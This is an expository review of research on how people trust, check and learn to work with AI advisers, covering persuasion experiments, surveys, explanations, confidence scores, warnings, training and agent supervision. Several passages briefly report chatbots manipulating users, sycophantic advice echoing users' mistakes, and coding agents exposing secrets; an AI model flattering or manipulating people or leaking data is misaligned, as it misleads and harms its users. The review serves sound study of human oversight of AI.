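The fourth experiment also compared the chatbot, now GPT-5, with human advisers. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 people online and paired some of them up. One person in each pair argued for a randomly assigned answer. The others talked to GPT-5. All the decision-makers received feedback. Across all conversations, 83% of people who talked to GPT-5 ended up agreeing with it, compared with 65% of those who talked to a human adviser.

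A record of correct answers made the AI more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right all four times before and 55% if it had been right twice. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be chance. Perhaps people expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so rely more on its record to predict its next answer. Jones and colleagues also consider the possibility that the human advisers knew too little to explain even a correct answer well. The human advisers' typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for GPT-5. When arguing for the right answer, they still made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

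The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it limits what one can conclude from the gap between 83% and 65%. The human advisers were strangers defending answers they often didn't believe, and a doctor or an experienced colleague would presumably do better. Participants also weren't told whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI, but 53% of those who talked to a human thought they were talking to an AI too. The experiment is better evidence that people find AI arguments persuasive than that they prefer AI advisers to human ones.

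### Months of use

Five short conversations can't settle how trust develops over months, and studies that follow people for that long usually measure something else.

The longest of these studies comes from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien in Tübingen, which surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) lists 1,007 people in the first wave and 514 in the last, about three-quarters of them AI users. The surveys asked about trust in AI, attitudes toward it and willingness to hand it tasks. *Handing over the Pen?* (Luther and Kimmerle) describes one of the measures, in which people rated on a four-point scale how much AI help they would like with eight writing tasks, some personal and some professional.

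A six-wave, ten-month study of more than 1,000 Americans found that people became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it, according to *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, a summary by the podcast network WRKdefined. The decline was steepest for personally meaningful activities, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary does not give the size of these changes.

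It also interprets the decline as calibration, with people learning where AI is useful. That may be part of the explanation, but a survey of preferences can't establish it, because calibration depends on how well the AI performs, which these questions don't measure. Someone may decide to write their own wedding speech however good the AI's version would be. Worries about privacy could explain the change in disclosure. Half the sample also dropped out, which can shift an average even if nobody changes their mind, although the share of AI users in the remaining sample hardly changed.

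A fall in stated willingness also does not mean that people use AI less. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) surveyed 1,106 employed Americans and found that 20% said AI now did at least one task they used to hand to a coworker or contractor. People can dislike AI's effect on society and still use its answers. Gallup found in 2026 that Americans had become both more familiar with AI and more negative about it. Among adults under 30, the share who thought it did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year.

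People give mixed answers when asked how AI errors affected their trust. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by chatbots. About two-thirds of the users had noticed some, and 14% weren't sure whether they had. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group had apparently never heard of hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One of them wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure".

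Unchanged trust could mean that someone had expected errors all along, or that they ignored the ones they saw. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the stakes, as one would hope, but the survey didn't measure whether they checked more when more was at stake.

A six-month pilot in an academic setting came closer to measuring performance. Over three waves, the share of participants using AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. They relied on it most for difficult problems, where they were least accurate. They got 95% of the easiest problems right but only 48% of the hardest, and were much more confident than their results justified. This gap is between easy and hard problems, not earlier and later waves, so it doesn't show that people got worse with practice. The pilot had no comparison group without AI, and the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 21 to 23 people. It does suggest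 that people can use AI daily and still judge their own results poorly, as we would expect if they miss some of their errors.

The best behavioural evidence from outside the laboratory comes from students. Zheng, Hao and colleagues analysed 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT-4 during science, mathematics and economics quizzes in autumn 2023 in *Do Students Rely on AI?*. For each conversation, they recorded whether the AI was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed its response and whether the student's final answer was right. They could therefore also identify students who followed good advice and still got the answer wrong.

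Students relied on the AI little overall, which seems to conflict with the high starting trust that Jones and colleagues found. But the circumstances were very different. When these students used ChatGPT, it was less than a year old, and many of them barely knew it. It had also just replaced the human study partners they had worked with for eight weeks. Jones and colleagues' students met a chatbot in 2025 or later and had to talk to it before answering again. Starting trust probably isn't fixed, and it may have risen in the years between the two studies.

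Zheng and colleagues also found that poor patterns of reliance often persisted, with students struggling to change their approach after an unsuccessful first attempt. In the experiments, too, using an AI again didn't by itself teach people to use it better. But the sessions in Zheng's study lasted 30 minutes and the students averaged fewer than two conversations each, so the patterns had very little time to change.

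## Which aids help people rely on AI at the right times

If practice alone doesn't teach people when to accept an AI's answers, designers can try adding an explanation, a confidence score or a warning. They can also make people answer before seeing the AI's answer, or train them in advance. A useful aid gets people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting many more of its right ones. Money and immediate feedback together did this in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. Nearly all the evidence on other aids comes from single sessions.

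### Explanations

When an AI explains its answer, a reader who follows the reasoning may find a faulty step and reject the answer. But the explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The students answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was either written or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Only the explanation raised students' confidence, but it did not make them more accurate.

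In a second experiment, 100 students in five groups of 20 solved ten puzzles each, and the AI was wrong on four of the ten. Students who read written explanations corrected 13 of the 80 AI errors their group faced (16.2%), and students who saw a probability for each possible answer corrected 30 of 80 (37.5%). However, in the paper's August 2026 revision, the differences among the four groups with AI fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055). Differences at least that large would appear about one time in 18 even if the aids had no effect. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, so the groups may have faced different mistakes.

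The ranking reversed when 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The AI was again wrong on four questions out of ten.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | AI's written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
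| LSAT | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT | Expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the LSAT questions, the AI alone would have scored 60%, and only the students who read its explanations scored higher. They accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, which few aids achieve, though they still missed more than half of the errors. The paper reports identical statistical results for overall score and errors corrected, which is unlikely for two different measures, so one may be a copying mistake. The advantage in overall score still seems reliable because separate comparisons between the groups support it.

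Other recent work is less encouraging about explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people predicted facts about individuals from census and student records. Explanations did not change their accuracy, but people followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) likewise reports that explanations can make people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those are right or wrong. One reason may be that people judge explanations by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where teams answered questions with AI help, the features of an explanation that predicted a correct answer differed from the features people trusted.

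### When checking costs less than solving

According to an older account, people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they expect to gain from checking, which may explain why explanations help on some tasks and not on others. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022), people solved mazes with simulated AI advice. The more obvious an explanation made the AI's mistake, the less people overrelied on it. Vasconcelos and colleagues saw no lower limit to overreliance, since people did not follow advice they knew to be wrong, but they tested the most obvious explanations on only 31 additional people.

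A simple model shows what follows. Suppose a problem takes s minutes to solve and the AI's answer takes c minutes to check. The AI is wrong with probability p, and an error that nobody catches costs L minutes to repair later. Checking always finds an error, and the person then solves the problem alone. The average costs are:

accept without checking = p × L

check first = c + p × s

solve it alone = s

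Checking an AI's answer is better than solving the problem yourself when c is less than (1 − p) × s, where c is the time it takes to check, s is the time it takes to solve, and p is the chance that the AI is wrong. If the AI is fairly reliable, this roughly means that checking takes less time than solving. Checking is better than accepting the answer unchecked only when c is less than p × (L − s), where L is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, measured in equivalent time. Both conditions assume that checking catches every error and that you then solve the problem yourself.

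Suppose a person can solve a problem in ten minutes, an uncaught error wastes an hour, and the AI is wrong one time in five. If checking the AI's answer takes two minutes, and the person solves the problem themselves when the answer is wrong, this takes four minutes on average. Accepting every answer unchecked wastes twelve minutes on average, and solving the problem without the AI takes ten. If the explanation is so hard to follow that checking takes nine minutes, the average rises from four minutes to eleven, and the person might as well ignore the AI. If the AI improves until it is wrong one time in fifty, accepting its answers wastes only 1.2 minutes on average, so even the two-minute check is no longer worth making. To keep people checking as AI improves, explanations therefore have to become quicker to check, unless the remaining errors waste much more time.

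This fits many of the results. People can trace a marked route through a maze faster than they can find one. LSAT questions and their explanations are both arguments in words, so a reader can compare them. Students given written explanations of visual puzzles had to turn the sentences back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may take extra mental effort. An explanation of why a person probably earns a high salary doesn't let the reader check whether they do.

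This account remains uncertain because Cohen and colleagues didn't measure how much effort checking took, and their two tasks differed in several other ways, including the AI model. It also doesn't easily explain why students who read expert explanations scored 17 points lower than students who read the AI's, since both kinds explained the same LSAT questions in words. The AI's explanations may have been easier to follow, as students rated them clearer (4.40 out of 5, compared with 3.70).

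The evidence on links to sources better supports the idea that aids help by making answers easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues found that links were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. They argue that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. In medicine, too, people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

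### Confidence scores and past accuracy

A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. A report of past accuracy shows how often the system has been right, either overall or on cases like the current one. Confidence scores and accuracy on similar cases could direct people's attention to the answers most likely to be wrong, but overall accuracy can't, because it is the same for every answer.

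Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared these displays in *Beyond Predictions* by asking 272 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $80,000. Each person made 40 judgements and learned after each one whether it was right. The AI was right on 80% of the profiles, and people without AI scored 78.0%.

The table shows how the groups with AI did. The last three columns compare their odds of following the AI with those of people who saw only its prediction. An odds ratio above 1 means they were more likely to follow it.

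| Shown with the AI's prediction | Average score | AI right | AI wrong, score low | AI wrong, score high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "80% accurate" overall | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 (unclear) | 1.3 (unclear) |
| Confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

The overall figure made people follow the AI more, but their scores were not reliably better than those of people without AI. The group shown confidence scores and the group shown accuracy on similar cases did score better than people without AI. Both groups also scored higher than the AI alone, which shows that people added something of their own. Their gains over people who saw only the AI's prediction were smaller, at 3.5 and 2.5 points, and Behzad and colleagues don't report whether these gains could be due to chance.

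Behzad and colleagues had chosen the profiles so that half of the AI's errors came with a high confidence score. People who saw either confidence scores or the AI's accuracy on similar cases followed these confident errors more often than people who saw neither. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article that applies the same study to medicine, calls accuracy on similar cases "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original figures support a weaker claim. People who saw that information followed confident errors somewhat less often than people who saw confidence scores, but the difference could be due to chance.

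A confidence score is therefore useful only to the extent that it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the AI often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which may be why the probabilities didn't help. A chatbot's stated confidence is a doubtful substitute. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that it reflects how firmly the model sticks to an answer more than whether the answer is right.

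More detailed uncertainty displays don't necessarily help either. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested displays that marked uncertainty on small pieces of text, on relations within the answer, or on the answer as a whole. Marking small pieces made people agree with the AI more, but there was no evidence that they caught more errors. Marking relations made people click fewer links and run fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

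Confidence scores may also affect how well people judge themselves. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), one group saw an AI's original, badly calibrated confidence scores, and another saw a corrected version. Between the first and third phases, the calibration error of the people who saw the original scores fell by about a third, from 0.063 to 0.041. The other group's didn't improve. If this holds up elsewhere, people may not learn the most from the display that gives the most accurate information.

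### Making people answer first

A design can also delay the AI's answer, hide it until the user asks, or require the user to answer first, so that users have their own view to compare with the AI's. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing. The best-known early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), found that they could reduce overreliance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a later study, had everyone answer before seeing any advice, then compared ordinary advice with three altered versions. One carried a disclaimer, one highlighted the words the model was least sure of, and one gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer it implied. The altered versions reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people take less advice of any kind, including good advice. The version with the implied answer helped people stick to their own judgement when they should,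 but it took them much longer to work through. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the AI, and only on the LSAT questions.

Leaving out the AI's judgement may still be worthwhile where its errors do the most harm. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters working alone with raters who saw various combinations of an AI's evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence. When the AI was wrong, seeing its evidence, reasoning and judgements together cut raters' odds of a correct label by more than half compared with working alone. Raters who saw no judgement did only slightly worse than those working alone, and that difference could be due to chance.

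Forcing people to think has had mixed results on longer tasks. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Most differences in overreliance between the forcing designs were not statistically significant, and people judged the faulty work less accurately than the sound work.

### Warnings

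The usual warning is a line under the chat box telling users that AI can make mistakes. It is easy to show, but it applies to every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which ones to check. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the aids they reviewed. In one study they describe, such a warning didn't change how medical students took diagnostic advice from ChatGPT.

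A longer warning can change people's attitudes without protecting them from errors. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with a total of 1,223 Americans. Most read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some first read a passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and invent evidence, a technique psychologists call inoculation. Participants then rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with statements about the economy.

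The inoculation lowered trust in AI in both experiments. In the first, neither the inoculation nor ChatGPT's standard disclaimer detectably changed the article's influence. In the second, the inoculation group was influenced slightly less, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = .071). A correction shown after the article did reduce its influence. The correction said that the article's evidence was largely wrong and gave the main criticisms of the theory.

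The difference between corrections and inoculation could easily be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that corrections work better. Together, the two removed any influence the researchers could detect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that inoculated readers were more suspicious but knew too little economics to find the flaws. That seems plausible, and it is a problem for general warnings, since people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. Corrections are limited too, because someone must already know that the answer is wrong.

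*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports a similar gap between trust and judgement in an experiment with 500 people. Some saw only the standard disclaimer, while others went through a set of cards, each describing one risk with an example of a bad answer to a health question. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about risks specific to health lowered it further. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. The experiment measured only attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the cards would help people spot errors.

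Warnings look more useful when they point to something specific. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that showed users a chatbot's manipulative tactics. With this disclosure, the chatbot changed people's beliefs less, and they rated its intentions much less favorably (3.51, compared with 5.02 without it).

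The timing of a warning may also matter. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbot design, people complied less often when a warning appeared at the relevant moment, although they didn't report noticing the manipulation any more than others did. Software may be able to recognise manipulation from its wording, but the same approach may not work for honest factual mistakes, which can look exactly like right answers.

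### Literacy training

Training aims to give people a better mental model of AI before they use it. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged about 13 to 15 learned how chatbots produce text and why they fail, and practised improving prompts and judging answers. Two days later they used a chatbot to work on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

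The 76 pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% among the 40 pupils who hadn't. When they used a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other pupils. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final work was modestly better. They accepted slightly fewer of the good prompts (74.4% against 79.2%), but that gap could be chance. So the workshop seems to have made pupils more discerning, rather than just less willing to use the chatbot.

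The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the groups may have differed beforehand. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Clerc and colleagues didn't test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources, and two days is too short to show that a habit will last. Still, they measured what pupils did as well as what they thought, and pupils didn't practise the science problems in the workshop.

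### Conversational tone

Companies often make chatbots friendly because users like it. But a friendly tone does not show whether an answer is right, so it is risky if the tone makes users agree with the chatbot more often.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and randomly assigned them a warm or a neutral chatbot. Both chatbots were wrong half the time. People could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often than those with the neutral one. Some people always checked the answers, while others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they already trusted them, and less on the particular answer.

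Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but using ordinary web search was not. A second AI can also confirm a mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams failed to follow correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI agreed with their wrong answer.

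## What makes some people better at working with AI

People differ a lot in how they use the same AI. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, some people checked every answer and others checked none. If such differences come from a skill, people could learn it and perhaps carry it over to later systems. The evidence that doing well with AI differs from doing well alone is fairly good, but the evidence that people get better at working with AI through practice is mostly correlational.

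### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on mathematics, physics or moral reasoning, some alone and some with a chatbot running on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Raw scores would be hard to compare, because one person may get harder questions or a better chatbot than another. So Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a way to model people's answers to a set of questions in terms of underlying traits (Bürkner, 2021, *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan*).

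A simple model of this kind looks like this:

log-odds of a right answer alone = θ − b

log-odds of a right answer with AI = κ + m − b

Here θ is the person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability when working with AI, and b is the difficulty of the question. Both abilities are zero for the average person, so m is the strength of the chatbot when an average person uses it. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of being right, and 1.5 means about 82%.

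Suppose two people each have an even chance of answering a question correctly alone, so θ and b are both zero. With a chatbot of strength 1, the chance rises to 82% for the person with a κ of 0.5 and to 62% for the person with a κ of −0.5, a difference that testing them alone would not reveal.

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, report that a model treating θ and κ as separate abilities predicted people's answers better than a model with only one ability, by a margin five times its standard error. This suggests that θ and κ are different abilities. The researchers also found no sign that some people were good with AI only on easy questions and others only on hard ones.

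Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama raised it by 23. Stronger users still scored highest, but weaker users gained the most, partly because they had more room to improve. Someone who already has an 88% chance of being right can gain at most 12 points.

### Whether teams beat the AI alone

According to Northeastern University's article about the research, *Want to get better at using AI?*, people alone got about 56% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Adding the gains from working with AI to 56% gives 85% with GPT-4o and 79% with Llama. People working with either model therefore seem to do better than the people or the model alone, though the scores for the models alone are probably too low.

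The data appear to come from a Microsoft study with the same two models and the same subjects. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested each model alone in more than one way. In one test, the model could reply only with the letter of an answer, which left it no room to work through the problem. In another it could reply freely, as it did when talking to users. Averaged over all 396 questions, the subject scores come to roughly this:

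| Model | People alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free reply | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 39% | 64% | 69–73% |

The letter-only scores match the figures in the Northeastern article. When GPT-4o could reply freely, it beat the teams by about nine points overall, and in every subject except moral reasoning. The raw gains over people alone, about 20 points for GPT-4o and 9 to 12 for Llama, are also smaller than Riedl and Weidmann's estimates. Their estimates adjust for ability and difficulty, and the gain on a typical question may be larger than the average gain because very easy and very hard questions leave less room for improvement.

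Teams beat Llama mostly because of the moral questions, on which Llama scored 49%, people alone 79%, and teams 72% to 74%. Someone who copied Llama's answers in mathematics and physics but answered the moral questions alone would have scored about 70% overall, roughly as well as the teams.

AI help still did more good than harm. People who answered a question alone before using the chatbot went on to correct 54% of their wrong answers and abandon 10% of their right ones. To see why people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations where the person got a question wrong even though GPT-4o always got it right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%. Often the person had asked a slightly different question or left out necessary information.

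So the teams lost points mainly because people asked the AI poor questions, and less often because they rejected good answers. Chang and colleagues made this more likely by stopping people from copying and pasting the test question. But problems outside the experiment rarely come as a written question with four options, so describing a problem well is probably useful there too.

Other research gives little reason to expect that a person and an AI working together will usually do better than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled earlier experiments and found that the team's relative performance depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, the average effect favoured teams but could have been due to chance.

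Models far stronger than GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B are now available. With an AI that gets nearly all such questions right, people could score well just by giving it the whole question and accepting its answer. We can therefore infer little about current systems from the gains of 29 and 23 points, and κ might measure something different when people use those systems.

### Knowing what the AI knows, and what you know

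Riedl and Weidmann found that people with better theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent knows, performed better when working with AI but not when working alone. The Northeastern article gives examples of how this ability affected prompts. Some people wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot that they were bad at mathematics and asked for an explanation suited to a 12-year-old.

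Riedl concludes that "There's no special AI skill", only ordinary soft skills. The statistical result is compatible with this, because it distinguishes the ability to work with AI from the ability to work alone, but not from the ability to work with other people. If Riedl is right, people may develop much of their ability outside their work with AI, and it may carry over well to new AI systems.

However, ChatBench did not include a separate test of theory of mind, so if the data do come from there, the scores must be based on what people wrote to the chatbot. The scores may then partly measure how clearly people write prompts. Riedl and Rosas report that people with a theory-of-mind score of zero gained nothing from AI, but the estimate is very uncertain (−0.07, with a range from −0.84 to 0.70).

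Riedl and Rosas also argue that people weren't simply copying the AI, because they improved even on questions it couldn't solve alone. But whether the AI can solve a question alone depends on how one tests it. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost never got right alone, even when it could reply freely, but that people got right with its help. In nearly half of those conversations, the model had given the correct answer. Good prompting may have helped the model reach that answer, but the person could then have copied it.

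Knowing one's own limits also seems to help. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, showed 732 people 160 photographs each and asked them to estimate the chance that the person pictured was over 21. A randomly chosen group saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

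Caplin and colleagues compared each person's confidence with their accuracy on photographs they judged without AI help. Someone who is right 60% of the time and feels 60% sure has good reason to give the AI's estimate a lot of weight, but someone equally accurate who feels 90% sure will tend to override it. Among people of equal ability, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI, by about 20% for each standard deviation.

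Caplin and colleagues found that people with low ability who knew it gained the most from AI. But people with low ability tended to judge themselves less accurately. The researchers estimate that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak performers nearly twice as much if everyone judged their own ability correctly. They assigned the AI at random but couldn't assign self-knowledge, so a trait related to self-knowledge may explain part of the result.

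### What people do in everyday conversations

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for good habits in ordinary use. Its AI Fluency Index, published in February, is based on 24 behaviours that Anthropic treats as signs of safe and effective work with AI. Eleven of them, such as clarifying a goal, giving examples or checking facts, are visible in a chat. Anthropic used Claude to mark each of these 11 as present or absent in 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026.

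In 85.7% of the conversations, people built on Claude's earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Anthropic calls this iteration and refinement. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. People in these conversations were also 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to notice missing context.

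Some of this pattern would appear even if iteration made nobody more careful, because longer conversations give people more chances to question Claude. If people had a 5% chance of questioning Claude in any one message, they would do so in about 10% of conversations with two messages and 40% of those with ten. A difficult task could also make people both continue the conversation and ask more questions. The index counts people's behaviors but doesn't measure whether those behaviors improved their results.

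More worryingly, in the 12.3% of conversations in which Claude produced code, a document or another finished-looking piece of work, people were less likely to notice missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1). They were, however, more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 points), specify a format (14.5) and give examples (13.4).

People making finished-looking work were 9.7 points more likely to iterate but did less questioning, even though iteration and questioning went together across the whole sample. Someone can easily revise a report's tone and layout five times without asking whether its figures are right.

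Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no questions. It also notes that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and that people may check the work outside the chat. Running a program is often a better test than asking Claude about it, so outside checks could explain much of the difference for code. Such checks seem less likely to explain it for a document, which people can question just as easily in the chat.

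### Whether people improve with practice

Anthropic's Economic Index report *Learning curves* (March 2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with all other users, based on conversations from one week in February. The longer-term users had a success rate about 10% higher.

The difference was about five percentage points. It fell to about three when Anthropic compared conversations about the same narrow kind of task, such as valuing a company, and was about four when Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the type of use and the user's country. People who had used Claude for longer also revised their work with it more often and were less likely to hand it a whole task.

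Anthropic says this is consistent with people learning by doing, but acknowledges that differences between the groups could also explain it. Early users may have been more technical from the start. The comparison within tasks shows that longer-standing users weren't just bringing easier kinds of work. But when an experienced analyst and a student both ask for a company valuation, the analyst will probably give Claude better information. Anthropic also says that a rise in sign-ups from about February brought in more casual users, who would have been among the newcomers.

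People who had little success may also have left. Suppose half of new users succeed in 80% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 50%, and nobody improves. New users then average 65%. If 80% of the more successful users are still there after six months, but only 40% of the less successful ones, the remaining users average 70%, which is five points higher without any learning.

Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded. A company that grades its product with its own model has a conflict of interest, but inflated scores wouldn't by themselves create a difference between the groups. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, an AI grader scored documents 4.9 points higher than people did, but the gap was similar for every group, so the comparisons between groups were still valid.

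Claude may have judged one group more leniently than the other, though. Longer-standing users might state their goals more clearly, which would make success easier to recognise. Claude could also mistake a convincing wrong answer for a success, especially if the user seemed satisfied. A user who accepted the error might then be rated more successful than one who noticed it and gave up.

To settle whether practice helps, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and check their work independently. *Principal Trait Analysis* (2026) came somewhat closer by looking in chat logs for habits that predicted how well people did. Habits that predicted results in one group of students mostly failed to improve predictions for another group, so the paper concludes that the habits don't meet the usual definition of a skill. It suggests that the students may have lacked the feedback they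 needed to improve, or that the study was too short to show improvement.

Some evidence suggests that feedback helps people work with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, most of which gave people little opportunity to learn. Human–AI teams tended to do better in studies that told people the outcomes. Explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also received feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. But these comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain the results.

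Teaching people directly has had mixed results. The pupils in the workshop run by Clerc and colleagues handled poor prompts better two days later, but their scores remained limited. In the *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* experiment, pairs who had to follow a set procedure for working with AI wrote lower-scoring documents than pairs who used it as they liked. Adjusting for length removed about a third of that difference. People can probably learn to work better with AI, but a set of approved habits won't necessarily help them.

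### Getting good answers and catching bad ones

Most of these results measure how often people end up with a good answer. For safety, how people respond when the AI gives them a bad answer matters at least as much, and people who often get good answers with AI may not be good at handling bad ones.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI. When people shared their own mistakes with the AI, its advice got worse, and so did their final rankings. Training in how to write prompts made the AI less likely to repeat people's wrong rankings, but their mistakes still affected its advice.

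*Human-AI Collaboration in Large Language Model-Integrated Building Energy Management Systems* (2026) suggests that people who know more about AI differ from others mainly in how they use its output, not in how well they obtain it. But only one of the study's 20 measures showed a significant difference, about as many as one would expect by chance.

Final scores can also hide how well people spot errors. As *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) points out, someone may correctly distrust an AI's answer but still get the question wrong because they can't solve it alone. The ability to solve questions alone may weaken if people rely on AI for long enough.

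Suppose Lena writes excellent prompts and gets 90 right answers out of 100 from an AI. She accepts everything, so she scores 90. Sam's prompts are worse, and he gets only 80 right answers. He accepts those and finds and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so he also scores 90. Riedl and Weidmann's model would give them about the same κ.

Now suppose they both move to work where the AI gets only 60 answers right, however well they ask. Lena scores 60, and Sam scores 80 if he still corrects half of the errors. The same difference would matter with an agent that made mistakes no prompt could prevent, or with a system that misled its users on purpose. None of these studies shows that people who are good at getting answers from AI are also good at noticing when those answers are wrong.

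## How people supervise AI agents as they gain practice

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does no harm until somebody acts on it. An agent may delete a file or send a message before anyone has reviewed the action, and some of the damage may never show in the finished work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a coding agent can expose a secret by reading a file and leave no trace in the code it writes.

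Long tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 98% of the time, it has a 55% chance of finishing a 30-step task without a mistake. If it has to redo everything from its first mistake onwards and a person checks only at the end, it wastes about eight of the 30 steps on average. Checking after every tenth step cuts the waste to about three steps. Checking after every step cuts it to 0.6, but requires 30 checks.

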